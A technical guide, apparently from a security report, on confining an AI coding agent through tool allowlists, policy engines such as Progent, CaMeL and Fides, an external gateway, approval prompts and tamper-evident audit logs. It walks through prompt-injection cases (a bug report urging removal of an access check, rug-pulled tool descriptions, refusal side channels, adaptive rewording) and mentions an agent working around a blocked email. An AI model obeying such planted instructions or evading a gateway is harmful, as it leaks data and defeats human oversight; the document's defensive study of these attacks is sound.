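An allowlist names a tool, but whoever runs the MCP server decides what the tool does. The model reads the tool's description to work out when and how to use it, and the server can change that description later. Podala Narasimha lists this "rug-pull redefinition" among the threats to agents. A new description can contain hidden instructions, and Chu warns that a malicious server can use these to extract data while looking like any other tool provider.

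An update can cause problems even without malicious intent. Suppose the code host adds an `auto_merge` argument to `open_pull_request` and turns it on by default. Alice's entry still matches, but the code host now merges the agent's changes without waiting for a colleague.

Her team can prevent both problems by pinning each description, as follows.

1. When somebody approves a tool, save its name, description and list of arguments, along with a hash of all three.
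2. Compare the hash every time the agent connects to the server and every time the server sends a new list of tools.
3. If the hash differs, withhold the tool until a person has compared the old and new versions.
4. Refuse any argument that is missing from the saved list, and state important values explicitly so that a new default cannot change them.

In Zhou and Zhang's ETDI scheme, the provider signs each version of a tool's definition and declares the permissions the tool needs. A signature identifies the source of a definition but does not show that the tool is safe. If the server's code changes but the description stays the same, neither a signature nor a hash will reveal it. The team can pin the version of a local server, but for a remote server it has to rely on the operator and on narrow credentials.

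Alice should try each tool on test data before she adds it to the allowlist, because reading its description carefully is not enough. Yan (2026) notes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that no central authority verifies whether MCP descriptions fully describe what tools do. Yan also had a language model sort 100 tools by their likely consequences, using only their names, descriptions and arguments. The model agreed with people on the main action for 90% of the tools, but on the complete set of actions for only 69%. The people saw only that text too, so even full agreement would not have shown what the tools really do.

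### Progent

Progent applies rules like Alice's to individual tool calls, and several later studies have tested it. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet stated conditions. The conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list or match a text pattern. Two rules for the repair agent might look like this, in slightly simplified syntax.

```text
allow  query_staging  when { table == "orders" and rows <= 50 }
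forbid push_branch    when { branch == "main" }
```

For each call, Progent checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks anything that matches neither. It can then stop the agent, ask the user, or return an explanation so that the agent tries something else. Shi and colleagues used the last option in their tests.

People can write fixed rules that apply to every task and take priority over the rest, which a language model writes. At the start, the model sees only the user's request and the list of tools, so an outsider has had no chance to influence it. As the task continues, the model can propose changes. It first decides, without seeing the result, whether a tool call could justify a change, and only then reads the result and drafts a new policy.

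An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, compares the draft policy *P*′ with the current policy *P*. Let *A*(*P*′) and *A*(*P*) be the sets of tool calls they allow. If *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), the draft allows nothing new and takes effect immediately. Otherwise it needs approval, so the agent's permissions cannot grow without it, even if the model that writes the policy follows a hidden instruction. Shi and colleagues call this "monotonic confinement".

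If Alice asks the agent to fix bug 4127, the first policy might allow little more than reading the bug report. The report mentions empty orders, so the model proposes access to staging, which needs approval. Once the agent has found the `orders` table, the model can automatically narrow the rule to that table. If a hidden instruction then leads the model to propose adding `customers`, the solver flags the expansion.

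#### Results, and later tests

Shi and colleagues used two collections of tasks with planted attacks, AgentDojo, which simulates banking, team chat, travel and office work, and ASB, which covers ten kinds of agent. Narisetty and colleagues reran part of AgentDojo with a small open model. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 harder tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it learns more. These tasks have 33 tools each on average, compared with 20 in AgentDojo.

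| Test | Agent's model | Attacks that succeed, without and with Progent | Tasks completed, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (Shi and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 39.9%; 1.0% | About the same |
| ASB (Shi and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 70.3%; 3.9% | About the same |
| Part of AgentDojo (Narisetty and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8%; 4.2% | 45.2%; 27.1% (under attack) |
| AgentDyn (Li and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 37.8%; 1.7% | 53.3%; 6.7% |
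| AgentDyn (Li and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6%; 1.6% | 51.7%; 25.0% |

All these models are old by now, but the pattern is fairly clear. Progent stopped most attacks in every test, but the claim that it does so with little loss of usefulness held only for the simpler tasks. In AgentDyn, it had trouble assigning accurate permissions across the larger sets of tools, and the errors accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful. The agent completed only 6.7% of its tasks, and doing so little also made it hard to attack.

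Shi and colleagues measured the 1.0% attack success rate with a simulated careless user who approved every expansion, so the solver's check could not block anything. The figure therefore mostly reflects how well the language model wrote policies, and doesn't test Progent's central guarantee. Without any updates, the model's first policy cut the rate to 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed every policy and expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so such a reviewer would have few of them to approve or reject.

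An attacker who knows about Progent could attack the model that writes the policies. Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks, which raised the attack success rate only slightly. Narisetty and colleagues disguised the malicious action as a routine, approved step, and the attack success rate fell from 4.2% to 2.6%, probably because the milder wording was also less persuasive to the agent. They did not try attacks that use only permitted tools. *guardscope* (2026) counts theirs as the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. That overlooks the tests by Shi and colleagues, but the evidence is still thin.

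*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also objects that handwritten policies are prone to errors and that a poisoned tool result could cause an update that loosens the policy. The solver's check now prevents such an update from happening silently, but an inattentive person can still approve it. Policies also still take work to write. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) compares its own system with Progent on seven agents, which required writing policies by hand for the three agents that Progent's published policies did not cover.

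### Deriving the policy from tasks or logs

Much of the 2026 research is about automating this work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies gave people broad roles because nobody could adjust a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when somebody assigns the task.

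The weak point is how the software interprets the task. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) compares ideal policies with policies selected by a language model. With the ideal policies, no attack succeeded on any of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, even when the attacker adapted to the defence. With the model's policies, adaptive attacks succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios and in none of the others. Alice's request to the repair agent is trustworthy but usually short, and most of the detail is in a bug report that an outsider may have written.

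An allowlist can also start from logs. *AgentGuardian* (2026) describes a system that learns from past runs which inputs each tool normally receives and the order in which the agent calls its tools. *Pincer* (2026) uses logs to identify which files each earlier request needed, but warns that file names in those logs are untrusted because an attacker may have chosen them.

A log records what the agent did, which may be more than it needed to do. If the agent once read `customers` unnecessarily, a policy copied from the log will permit that from then on. Such unnecessary access is probably common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which six of eleven agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. Logs also omit legitimate work that happens once a year. *SkillScope* (2026) usefully suggests replaying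 typical tasks to find out whether they need a given action.

*ActGov* (2026) divides the work most sensibly. A language model drafts rules from tool specifications, normal runs and successful attacks. A formal check then confirms that the draft preserves certain fixed limits, and an administrator reviews it before it takes effect. Alice could do something similar without special software by having a model draft a policy from two weeks of logs, deleting every entry she cannot connect to a task, and replaying twenty old bugs to see what breaks.

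### When to ask a person

Some requests will fall outside the list for good reasons, but sending them all to Alice for approval would soon cause consent fatigue, also called approval fatigue. At 200 model calls per bug and ten bugs a day, she would get 20 prompts a day even if only one call in a hundred led to a prompt. NIST compares consent fatigue to an attack on logins in which criminals send so many confirmation requests to someone's phone that the person eventually accepts one.

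Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. Better evidence comes from a test with dangerous commands, in which human testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to the website Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's data. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

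An automatic classifier caught 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic had an interest in this comparison because it used the results to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier. Even by Anthropic's count, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends using it in isolated environments. The classifier can reduce prompts, but a fixed refusal is better for anything the agent never needs, such as access to production.

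Letting people write rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group blocked less overreach than people who had to approve each action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133. Developers may judge commands better than Yan's participants judged purchases and emails, but an "ask" rule still leaves them to decide later.

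People who review finished code show a milder version of the same drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code could explain part of this, but it is still a concern for Alice because only a colleague's review would catch the harmful edit to `access.py`.

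*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review played a part in 105 of its 290 damage reports. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31 reports, the approval prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

Alice's team should therefore refuse most unlisted requests outright, with a short explanation so that the agent can try another way or report that it is stuck. A prompt should ask for approval only if the action is rare, serious and sometimes legitimate. For the repair agent, that might mean writing to the shared library, or publishing a branch after reading customers' addresses. Requests for access to production should never trigger a prompt, so that Alice cannot approve one by mistake.

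*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports an average of 0.75 prompts per harmless task for its approval designs. At that rate, someone who has an agent fix ten bugs a day would see seven or eight prompts. The paper adds that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the important ones remain, and that approval protects only against the effects the prompt covers. Each prompt should therefore show the result as well as the target, such as "change 3 files in the shared library, used by 12 services". *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether the user can undo the action.

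The prompt should not have an "always allow" button. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such options silently widen what the agent may do. If Alice approves the same request every week, it belongs in the policy, and she can propose adding it through the same second channel that other permission changes require.

Approving a whole plan may also work better than approving each step. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. People may read plans more carefully, or the plans may need more correction, but either way users aren't approving them automatically.

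### Checking the list

A reviewer needs the policy, a test copy of the agent's tools and about a month of logs.

1. Load an empty policy. All twelve tools should fail.
2. Restore the real policy and send each tool one request just inside its limits and one just outside, such as 50 rows and then 51. Only the requests inside the limits should succeed.
3. Choose five entries and ask Alice which task needs each one. Look for entries that no task has used in the past month, remove them and replay some old bugs.
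4. Add a new tool to a test MCP server, then change one word in the description of an existing tool. The gateway should withhold both until somebody approves them.
5. Write a test that tries to contact an outside address and to change a build setting. The connection should fail, and the altered setting should not reach the code host.
6. Read 50 rows from staging five times within one task. The fifth request should fail.
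7. Mark a test column as personal data, let the agent read it and have it push a branch. The gateway should hold the branch for approval.
8. Count last month's approval prompts and the share that people approved. Then send the approver a harmless imitation of a request that they ought to refuse. If they approve it, the team should cut the number of prompts before relying on them again.

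## Enforcing the rules outside the agent, and measuring the effect

An allowlist works only if a program checks each request against it and blocks the ones that don't match. Alice's team is safer running that check in a tool gateway, a separate program that receives the agent's requests and runs under an account the agent can't use. If the check ran inside the repair agent, between the model's request and the function that carries it out, a poisoned software package or a command from a misled model could switch it off.

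Security engineers have called such checkpoints reference monitors since the 1970s. Narisetty and colleagues list the classic requirements: the monitor must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. The need for verification is a good reason to use fixed rules instead of a second language model, which a hidden instruction could also mislead. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) counts such independent checks among the most reliable controls once an attacker has corrupted the agent's model or memory.

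### Conditions for the gateway to work

The agent must not hold credentials for its tools, because it could use them to bypass the gateway. In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026), the gateway attaches credentials only after it approves a call. Alice's team can have its credential broker attach them.

The agent must also have no network route to a tool or an outside service except through the gateway, because some services require no credential. If the gateway crashes, calls must fail, even though this stops the agent.

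The facts that the policy uses must come from sources the agent can't influence. A limit of 200 rows per task is useless if the agent itself reports how many rows it has read.

| Fact | Safe source | Unsafe source |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is calling | Its signed certificate | A name in the request |
| Whom it is working for | The delegated token | The model's text |
| Which tool and arguments it wants | The call that the gateway will forward | The agent's summary of the call |
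| How many rows the task has read | The gateway's own count | The agent's count |
| Whether a column holds personal data | The team's own records | The bug report |

### A design for Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha's October 2026 design applies these conditions to agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. The agent's container has no route to the Kubernetes API server, the program that accepts every change to the cluster. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials and call the API server.

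The API server then checks each change again. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a log for agents to free capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero. A separate agent with read-only tools summarises the log, so the planning agent never sees the raw line. If the planning agent proposes the change anyway, the gateway rejects it. If the gateway is misconfigured, a rule in the API server rejects it. That rule can also block the request if a thief sends it straight to the API server with a stolen token.

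However, the sample rule covers only accounts in the agents' own section of the cluster, so it misses the tool servers, which run in another section. Podala Narasimha says elsewhere in the design that such rules should match both sections, so a team that copies the sample has to add the tool servers' accounts.

When an action needs a person's approval, the gateway ties the approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments and sets an expiry time for the approval. An agent that gets approval to restart one service therefore can't use it to restart another.

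Alice can get a similar second check without Kubernetes. Her database account can be read-only, and the code host can block merges by `repair-agent`, so a mistake in the gateway's policy doesn't immediately cause an accident.

Podala Narasimha acknowledges that the design repeats the same limits in several places, where they can become inconsistent. The agent also has to send data to the model provider, so that route stays open. The study is careful but includes no measurements. It proposes experiments that would turn on the layers one at a time and count attacks and completed tasks, but nobody has yet reported results for a cluster.

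### How much each check adds

Ali and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a simpler system. In their design, a request *x* runs only if it meets four conditions:

*A*(*x*) and *P*(*x*) and *V*(*x*) and *R*(*x*) ≤ *τ*

*A* means that the credential's signature is valid. *P* means that the request satisfies the policy, which has four rules:

- The tool is on the list for the requester's role.
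- Only administrators can reach restricted data.
- The data belongs to the requester's own tenant, a customer or team whose data a shared system keeps apart from everyone else's.
- A delegated request has a trust score *t* of at least 0.65 out of 1.

*V* means that the program about to carry out the action has passed attestation of its code. *R* is a risk score from 0 to 100, and *τ* is the highest score allowed, normally 75. The score combines the risk in the text the agent has read, the user's behaviour and the sensitivity of the data:

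*R* = 0.35 × text risk + 0.25 × user risk + 0.20 × data risk + 20 × (1 − *t*)

Suppose a classifier gives a bug report a 100% probability of containing an injection, and the agent requests the most sensitive data. Text risk and data risk are then both 100. With a user risk of 50 and a trust score of 0.65, the total is 35 + 12.5 + 20 + 7 = 74.5, so the request passes. The threshold therefore blocks few attacks at its normal setting, and only 2.7% of those in the main test scored above it.

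The main test had 2,000 synthetic requests, of which 1,093 were attacks in eight families. The other 907 were harmless, but 352 of them broke a rule, so the right answer was to refuse those and allow the remaining 555. Ali and colleagues ran the requests through six configurations, then repeated the test on nine more sets of requests. The table gives averages over all ten sets.

| Configuration | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests refused |
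|---|---|---|
| Access by role | 70.5% | 0% |
| Access by role, with tenants kept apart | 74.3% | 0% |
| External policy and risk threshold | 76.7% | 4.3% |
| External policy plus credential check | 77.5% | 4.3% |
| External policy plus attestation check | 77.5% | 4.3% |
| External policy plus both checks | 77.5% | 4.3% |

External policy adds 6.2 percentage points over role-based access control, but most of this comes from separating tenants, which an ordinary access list can do. It adds only 2.3 points (before rounding) over a system that already separates tenants, and it refuses about 4% of legitimate requests. If three teams share the repair agent, Alice's company should separate their repositories before it buys a risk-scoring product.

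The identity checks add 0.8 points. In the main test, this gain came from eight requests with an acceptable role, tool, tenant and trust score but a credential that was forged or taken from another request. No other rule could catch them. All eight also came with altered code, so either the credential check or attestation was enough. When Ali and colleagues made the two faults independent, the credential check caught 61 of 92 such requests over ten sets, attestation caught 58, and together they caught all 92.

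The size of the gain depends on how many forged credentials the researchers put in, so a small gain doesn't mean that identity checks are worth little. The prototype would also accept a credential signed with a stolen key. It would accept an exact copy of an earlier request too, because its tokens don't expire and it keeps no record of those already used.

Even with every check on, 57.9% of memory-poisoning attacks and 46.6% of prompt injections in the main test succeeded. The checks allowed these requests because they used a permitted tool on permitted data in the right tenant. The repair agent's harmful edit to `access.py` would pass for the same reason.

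These percentages don't estimate how often attacks succeed in practice. The requests were structured records, not text that a model had to interpret, and the same researchers wrote both the attacks and the policy. For example, every privilege-escalation attack asked for a tool outside the requester's role, so every configuration stopped all 151. This confirms that the rule was enforced, but not that it would stop a cleverer attack.

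### Choosing how much legitimate work to refuse

A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate work. The figures below come from the main test, which used external policy but no identity checks.

| Threshold | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 37.7% |
| 60 | 83.0% | 18.6% |
| 75 | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| 90 | 73.7% | 3.6% |

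Lowering the threshold from 75 to 60 stops 92 more of the 1,093 attacks and refuses 77 more of the 555 legitimate requests, or about 0.84 extra refusals for each extra attack stopped. Ali and colleagues therefore suggest a lower threshold for anyone who considers a successful attack worse than 0.84 refused requests, as almost everyone would.

However, that figure is based on about two attacks for every legitimate request. If only one request in 1,000 were an attack, the lower threshold would stop about 84 more attacks per million requests and refuse about 139,000 more legitimate requests, or roughly 1,650 refusals for each additional attack stopped. This could be worthwhile for a tool that deletes databases, but it would make the agent useless if applied to a tool that reads source files. The researchers sensibly suggest stricter thresholds for tools that change things than for tools that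 only read. Alice's team would have to set these thresholds using its own logs, since its requests won't have the same mix of scores.

### Replaying AgentDojo's attacks

Ali and colleagues also tested a gateway on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated tasks and planted attacks from the previous section. AgentDojo lists the tool calls that complete each user's task and, for many attacks, the calls that achieve the attacker's goal. The researchers sent these calls through the gateway without running a model.

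This gateway had two rules. When a call sent or changed something, its destination had to appear in the user's request or the organisation's directory. High-risk actions, such as deleting a file or changing a password, needed a matching word in the request.

The gateway blocked 523 of 588 attack goals (88.9%) and allowed every listed call in 91 of 97 user tasks. Another 361 combinations of task and attack could not be judged this way, mostly because AgentDojo lists no calls for the attack.

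Of the 65 misses, 62 were in travel and team chat. In one chat attack, the agent sends a phishing link to a real colleague. The colleague is in the directory, so the destination is legitimate even though the message is harmful. In travel, some attacks ask for a calendar event or a hotel review, which have no suspicious destination.

Five of the six affected user tasks involved inviting somebody whose email address was on a web page but not in the directory. In the sixth, the rule didn't recognise the wording of the user's request to change a scheduled payment. The researchers didn't adjust the rules to fit the test, which makes the result more believable.

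Replay assumes an agent that obeys every injection, so it can't measure how often a real model would. It counts an attack as blocked if the gateway refuses any one of the listed calls, though a live agent might reach the same goal by another route. Replay also doesn't show that an agent would complete the 91 tasks, since a live agent might make other calls, be refused and give up.

### Tracking where data came from

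A gateway that checks each call separately can't determine whether the link in a chat message came from Alice or from a stranger's web page. CaMeL and Fides, two designs from 2025, track where data came from.

Suppose Alice asks an assistant to email Ben a summary of bug report 4127. CaMeL would handle this roughly as follows.

1. A planning model sees Alice's request but not the report. It writes a short program that reads the report, summarises it and emails the summary to Ben.
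2. An interpreter runs the program. It tags every value with its source and with who may read it.
3. For the summary, the interpreter calls a second model, which reads the report but can't use any tools.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy.

A hidden instruction in the report can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a step or change the recipient, because the planning model fixed both before the report was opened. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that permits email, where an injected instruction can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

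*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a system built at Microsoft that lets the model choose each step as it goes. Fides labels data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. Combined data gets the stricter label, so if Alice and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Chloe may read another, only Ben may read a text based on both.

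Fides uses the labels to enforce two rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the choice, and it may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Adding a bug report to the conversation would make the whole conversation untrusted, so Fides stores the report in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool or have a second, isolated model answer a question about it. The team can restrict that answer to yes or no, so an attacker has little room to hide an instruction in it.

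Labels can also stop the repair agent from leaking staging data through two calls that would each pass a per-call check. If the agent copies customers' addresses into a test file, the addresses keep their label, and the system can refuse to push the file to a repository that outsiders can read.

But the labels have to be right. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, which a company can't do for attacks nobody has seen. Narisetty and colleagues warn that Fides treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. Both designs can also leak information indirectly, for example through the order of an agent's tool calls.

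The repair agent poses a harder problem, because an outsider's bug report influences nearly every edit it makes. If Alice's team applied the rule about untrusted text strictly, the agent could fix almost nothing. The team could exempt edits, since a colleague reviews them, and use labels mainly to protect staging data.

### The cost in completed tasks

With its policies on, Fides running GPT-4o stopped every attack in AgentDojo, while 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running the same model. But when no attack was present, Fides completed only about 50% of tasks, averaged over AgentDojo's four groups, compared with about 84% for the ordinary agent. The policies are meant to block many of the lost tasks, such as a request to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Adding the policies to the ordinary agent without Fides's variables would have reduced completion further,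 to about 42%. A stronger model, o1, used the variables better.

CaMeL's developers reported a much smaller loss, from 84% of tasks completed to 77%, though the model had to process and write nearly three times as much text. Later tests are less favourable. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested live models against an adaptive attacker, a program that plants an injection, counts how often it works, and has a language model rewrite it up to six times. The table shows the results for three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks and includes Progent, the per-call system from the previous section, for comparison.

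| Agent's model | Attacks that succeed: no defence; Progent; CaMeL | Tasks completed without an attack: no defence; Progent; CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4%; 7.7%; 0.0% | 66.7%; 63.2%; 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7%; 3.6%; 0.3% | 63.2%; 57.9%; 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5%; 4.6%; 0.5% | 89.5%; 78.9%; 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7%; 1.5%; 1.8% | 77.2%; 73.7%; 52.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8%; 0.5%; 0.5% | 70.2%; 63.2%; 40.4% |

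CaMeL was the safest defence overall, but it lowered the task completion rate by 25 to 51 points. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it lowered the attack success rate by 1.3 points and the completion rate by 30. The models tested were small, and CaMeL requires a model to write a correct program before it has seen any data, so the completion rate would probably fall less with the best current models. Ma and colleagues didn't test CaMeL with a frontier model. They also didn't test Fides, so Fides's perfect score comes only from fixed attacks.

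Adaptive attacks matter most for filters that look for suspicious text. One such filter, PIGuard, stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28% of the adapted ones. In one case, the attacker replaced an obvious command with an ordinary-looking bill with the attacker's account number on it, and the agent paid it. Rewording an attack helps much less against CaMeL, because its policies depend on where the account number came from.

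A low success rate per attempt can also mislead, because an outsider can try many times, for example by filing a hundred bug reports. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model about a year old, in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

Vague requests also make attacks easier. With no defence, GPT-4o-mini followed the standard injection in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action to a document, compared with 43.3% where the user fully specified the task. The first group had only 24 cases, but a request like "fix bug 4127" is closer to those than to the fully specified ones.

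CaMeL also takes preparation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, had to add the exact format of each tool's results to the tool's description, because the planning model writes code for results it hasn't seen. The paper calls this a modest, one-time job. Policies are harder to prepare. On AgentDyn, the harder set of tasks from the previous section, CaMeL completed none with any model, according to earlier results that Ma and colleagues cite.

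CaMeL therefore suits repetitive jobs with a predictable sequence of steps, such as paying invoices. Debugging is rarely that predictable, so Alice's team will probably get more from per-call rules, harmless data in staging and careful review.

### What a refusal gives away

A blocked request can still help an attacker. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that follows a hidden instruction to read `/etc/shadow`, a protected system file. If the gateway refuses and the error is "permission denied" rather than "file not found", the agent can infer that the file exists and email that fact to the attacker. Similarly, an agent that tries 30 table names can learn which ones exist. Systems that track data by labeling it can miss this because no data left the file, so there is nothing to label.

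Chinaei proposes a monitor that records each refusal and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. In three hand-built scenarios, the monitor stopped all three attacks, including the one above, while a simpler monitor missed them. The test didn't use a live model, and Chinaei didn't measure how often the monitor blocks harmless calls. It could block them often, because agents routinely try something else after a refusal. In the published algorithm, the second refusal would also count against the third call, so one mistake could block the agent for the rest of its task. Alice's team would have to limit the rule to calls that send information out.

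A simpler precaution is to base refusals only on the allowlist. If the agent asks for `customers`, the gateway can respond that `query_staging` permits only the table `orders`. It gives the same response for a table that doesn't exist, because it refuses before contacting the database. The agent still gets enough information to try another approach, and the gateway can keep the details in a log that the agent can't read.

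An attacker can also learn from refusals what to ask for next. Ali and colleagues point out that if the gateway refuses an email address because it isn't in the directory, a misled agent could try to get the address added. The directory then needs the same protection as the policy. Repeated refusals are a useful warning, and Podala Narasimha recommends stopping the agent after several refusals and handing the task to a person.

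### Trying to get past the gateway

A reviewer can run these tests on a copy of the system with invented data.

1. From the agent's container, connect directly to the code host, the staging database and an outside website. Every attempt should fail.
2. Stop the gateway. The agent should be unable to use any tool.
3. Send a call whose arguments claim that it comes from Alice and that the task has read no rows yet. The gateway should ignore both claims.
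4. Load a policy that permits everything and try to write to staging, then to merge a pull request. The database and the code host should still refuse.
5. Request a forbidden table and one that doesn't exist. The two refusals should match in everything but the name.
6. Replay a month of legitimate calls and a set of attacks. Record how many of each the gateway refuses, and repeat the test after every change to the policy.
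7. Give the live agent a bug report with a hidden instruction, and rewrite the instruction several times after seeing what the agent does. Count the bugs it fixes as well as the attacks it resists.

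## Recording who did what, and withdrawing access

When a mistake or an attack gets past the allowlist, Alice's team has to find out what happened and cut off the agent's access. For both jobs, it needs records of which program acted, so that it can stop the right program and undo the right changes.

### A record of one tool call

The tool gateway is a good place to write these records, since every tool call passes through it and the agent can't edit the gateway's files. Suppose Alice asks for a fix to bug 4127, and the agent removes the check in `access.py` that limits customers to exporting their own orders. The gateway could record the edit like this.

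```json
{
  "sequence": 88213,
  "time": "2026-12-01T14:06:31Z",
  "agent": "spiffe://example.com/agents/orders/repair-agent",
  "instance": "build-7/copy-3",
  "credential": "certificate 5f20",
  "acting_for": "alice",
  "task": "bug-4127",
  "tool": "edit_file",
  "arguments": {
    "path": "src/exports/access.py",
    "change": "sha256:7c1e..."
  },
  "policy_version": "orders-23",
  "decision": "allowed",
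  "reason": "edit_file permits src/",
  "approver": null,
  "result": "file saved"
}
```

The gateway stores the text of the change separately and puts only its hash in the record. The `approver` field is empty because the policy allows such edits without approval. The record includes the policy version because the team may change the rules before anyone investigates. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends similar fields, including one that links all events in the same workflow, as `task` does here.

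Designers sometimes leave an action's arguments out of the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that an IETF draft's minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. For Alice, a record like that would show that a file was edited but not which one. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) proves more generally that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant record, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed it.

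The gateway should also record refusals. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that sends an email after a policy check has blocked an earlier version. If the log contains only the second attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was working around the policy. The gateway should save its decision before it forwards a call, then add the result. If it crashes in between, the record will have no result, and the team will know to check the service itself.

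### Tracing a bad pull request

Suppose Ben reviews the pull request, misses the deleted check and merges the change. Two days later, a customer finds somebody else's orders in an export. Alice can trace the fault as follows.

1. She looks up the deleted line in the repository's history. The commit (a saved set of changes) lists `repair-agent` as its author and includes the task and instance. The `push_branch` tool adds these details, so the model can't change them.
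2. The code host's log shows that the agent opened the pull request for Alice, and that Ben approved and merged it.
3. She searches the gateway's log for `bug-4127` and finds record 88213. Version 23 of the policy allowed any edit in `src/`.
4. Earlier in the same task, `read_issue` returned the bug report. An outside user had written that the check in `access.py` was causing the failure and should be removed.
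5. She searches for other reports by that user and for tasks in which the agent read them.

The outsider's sentence is a likely cause, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Alice can replay the task 20 times with the sentence and 20 times without it, using the same model version. If the agent removes the check in 14 runs with the sentence and in none without it, the sentence almost certainly contributed. If the two counts are similar, the model may have produced the bad fix on its own.

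When the agent shares a developer's login, the trace fails at the first step. The commit lists `alice` as its author, but Alice also edited files in `src/exports/` that afternoon from the same laptop, so the record doesn't show whether she or the agent made the commit. Nothing links the commit to a task, so she can't trace it to the bug report. The agent's program may have saved a transcript on her laptop, but she and the agent can both edit it, so it won't convince anyone who suspects her.

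Zhao and colleagues construct a similar case, in which a mail gateway records four emails from an agent's account but the agent's log lists only three. An auditor can't tell who sent the fourth, because a person might also have used the account.

### How platforms mark agents' actions

Some platforms now distinguish agents from people in their logs. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes fields that mark the actor as an agent and identify its session and the person who started it. Companies can view these events for 180 days. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), commits by its Copilot coding agent list Copilot as the author and the person as co-author, with a link to the session's log. GitHub describes these features for Copilot, so Alice's team has to add similar details to the repair agent's commits.

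Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* says that when an agent acts for a user, the logs record both identities. Microsoft has added an `agentType` field to its directory logs, but an agent's activity still appears among ordinary application or user events. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alert rules don't recognise the new values, so a company that starts using agent identities has to update its alerts.

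According to a post on AWS's security blog, log entries don't always show that an agent acted. When an agent uses an MCP server that AWS runs, the server adds its own name to the log entry, next to the developer's role. If the same agent runs an AWS command through its shell tool, the entry lacks that name, so a missing name doesn't show that a person acted. Companies that run their own MCP servers have to add an identifying mark themselves, and must trust that nobody has modified the server's code. Customers also need to switch on logging for these events.

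### Protecting the records

The gateway should send its records to storage that accepts new entries but no edits or deletions, under an account that the agent can't use. A hash chain then makes later changes visible. In *aiAuthZ*, the hash *h*ₙ of record *r*ₙ also depends on the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *r*ₙ)

If somebody edits a record in a hash chain, its hash and all later ones no longer match unless they recompute them. Computing the hashes with a secret key makes that harder. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a keyed chain exposed all 500 tampering attempts in a test, 100 for each of five kinds of tampering. However, the simulated attacker didn't have the key, and none of the attempts removed the newest records, which would leave a shorter chain that still looks valid.

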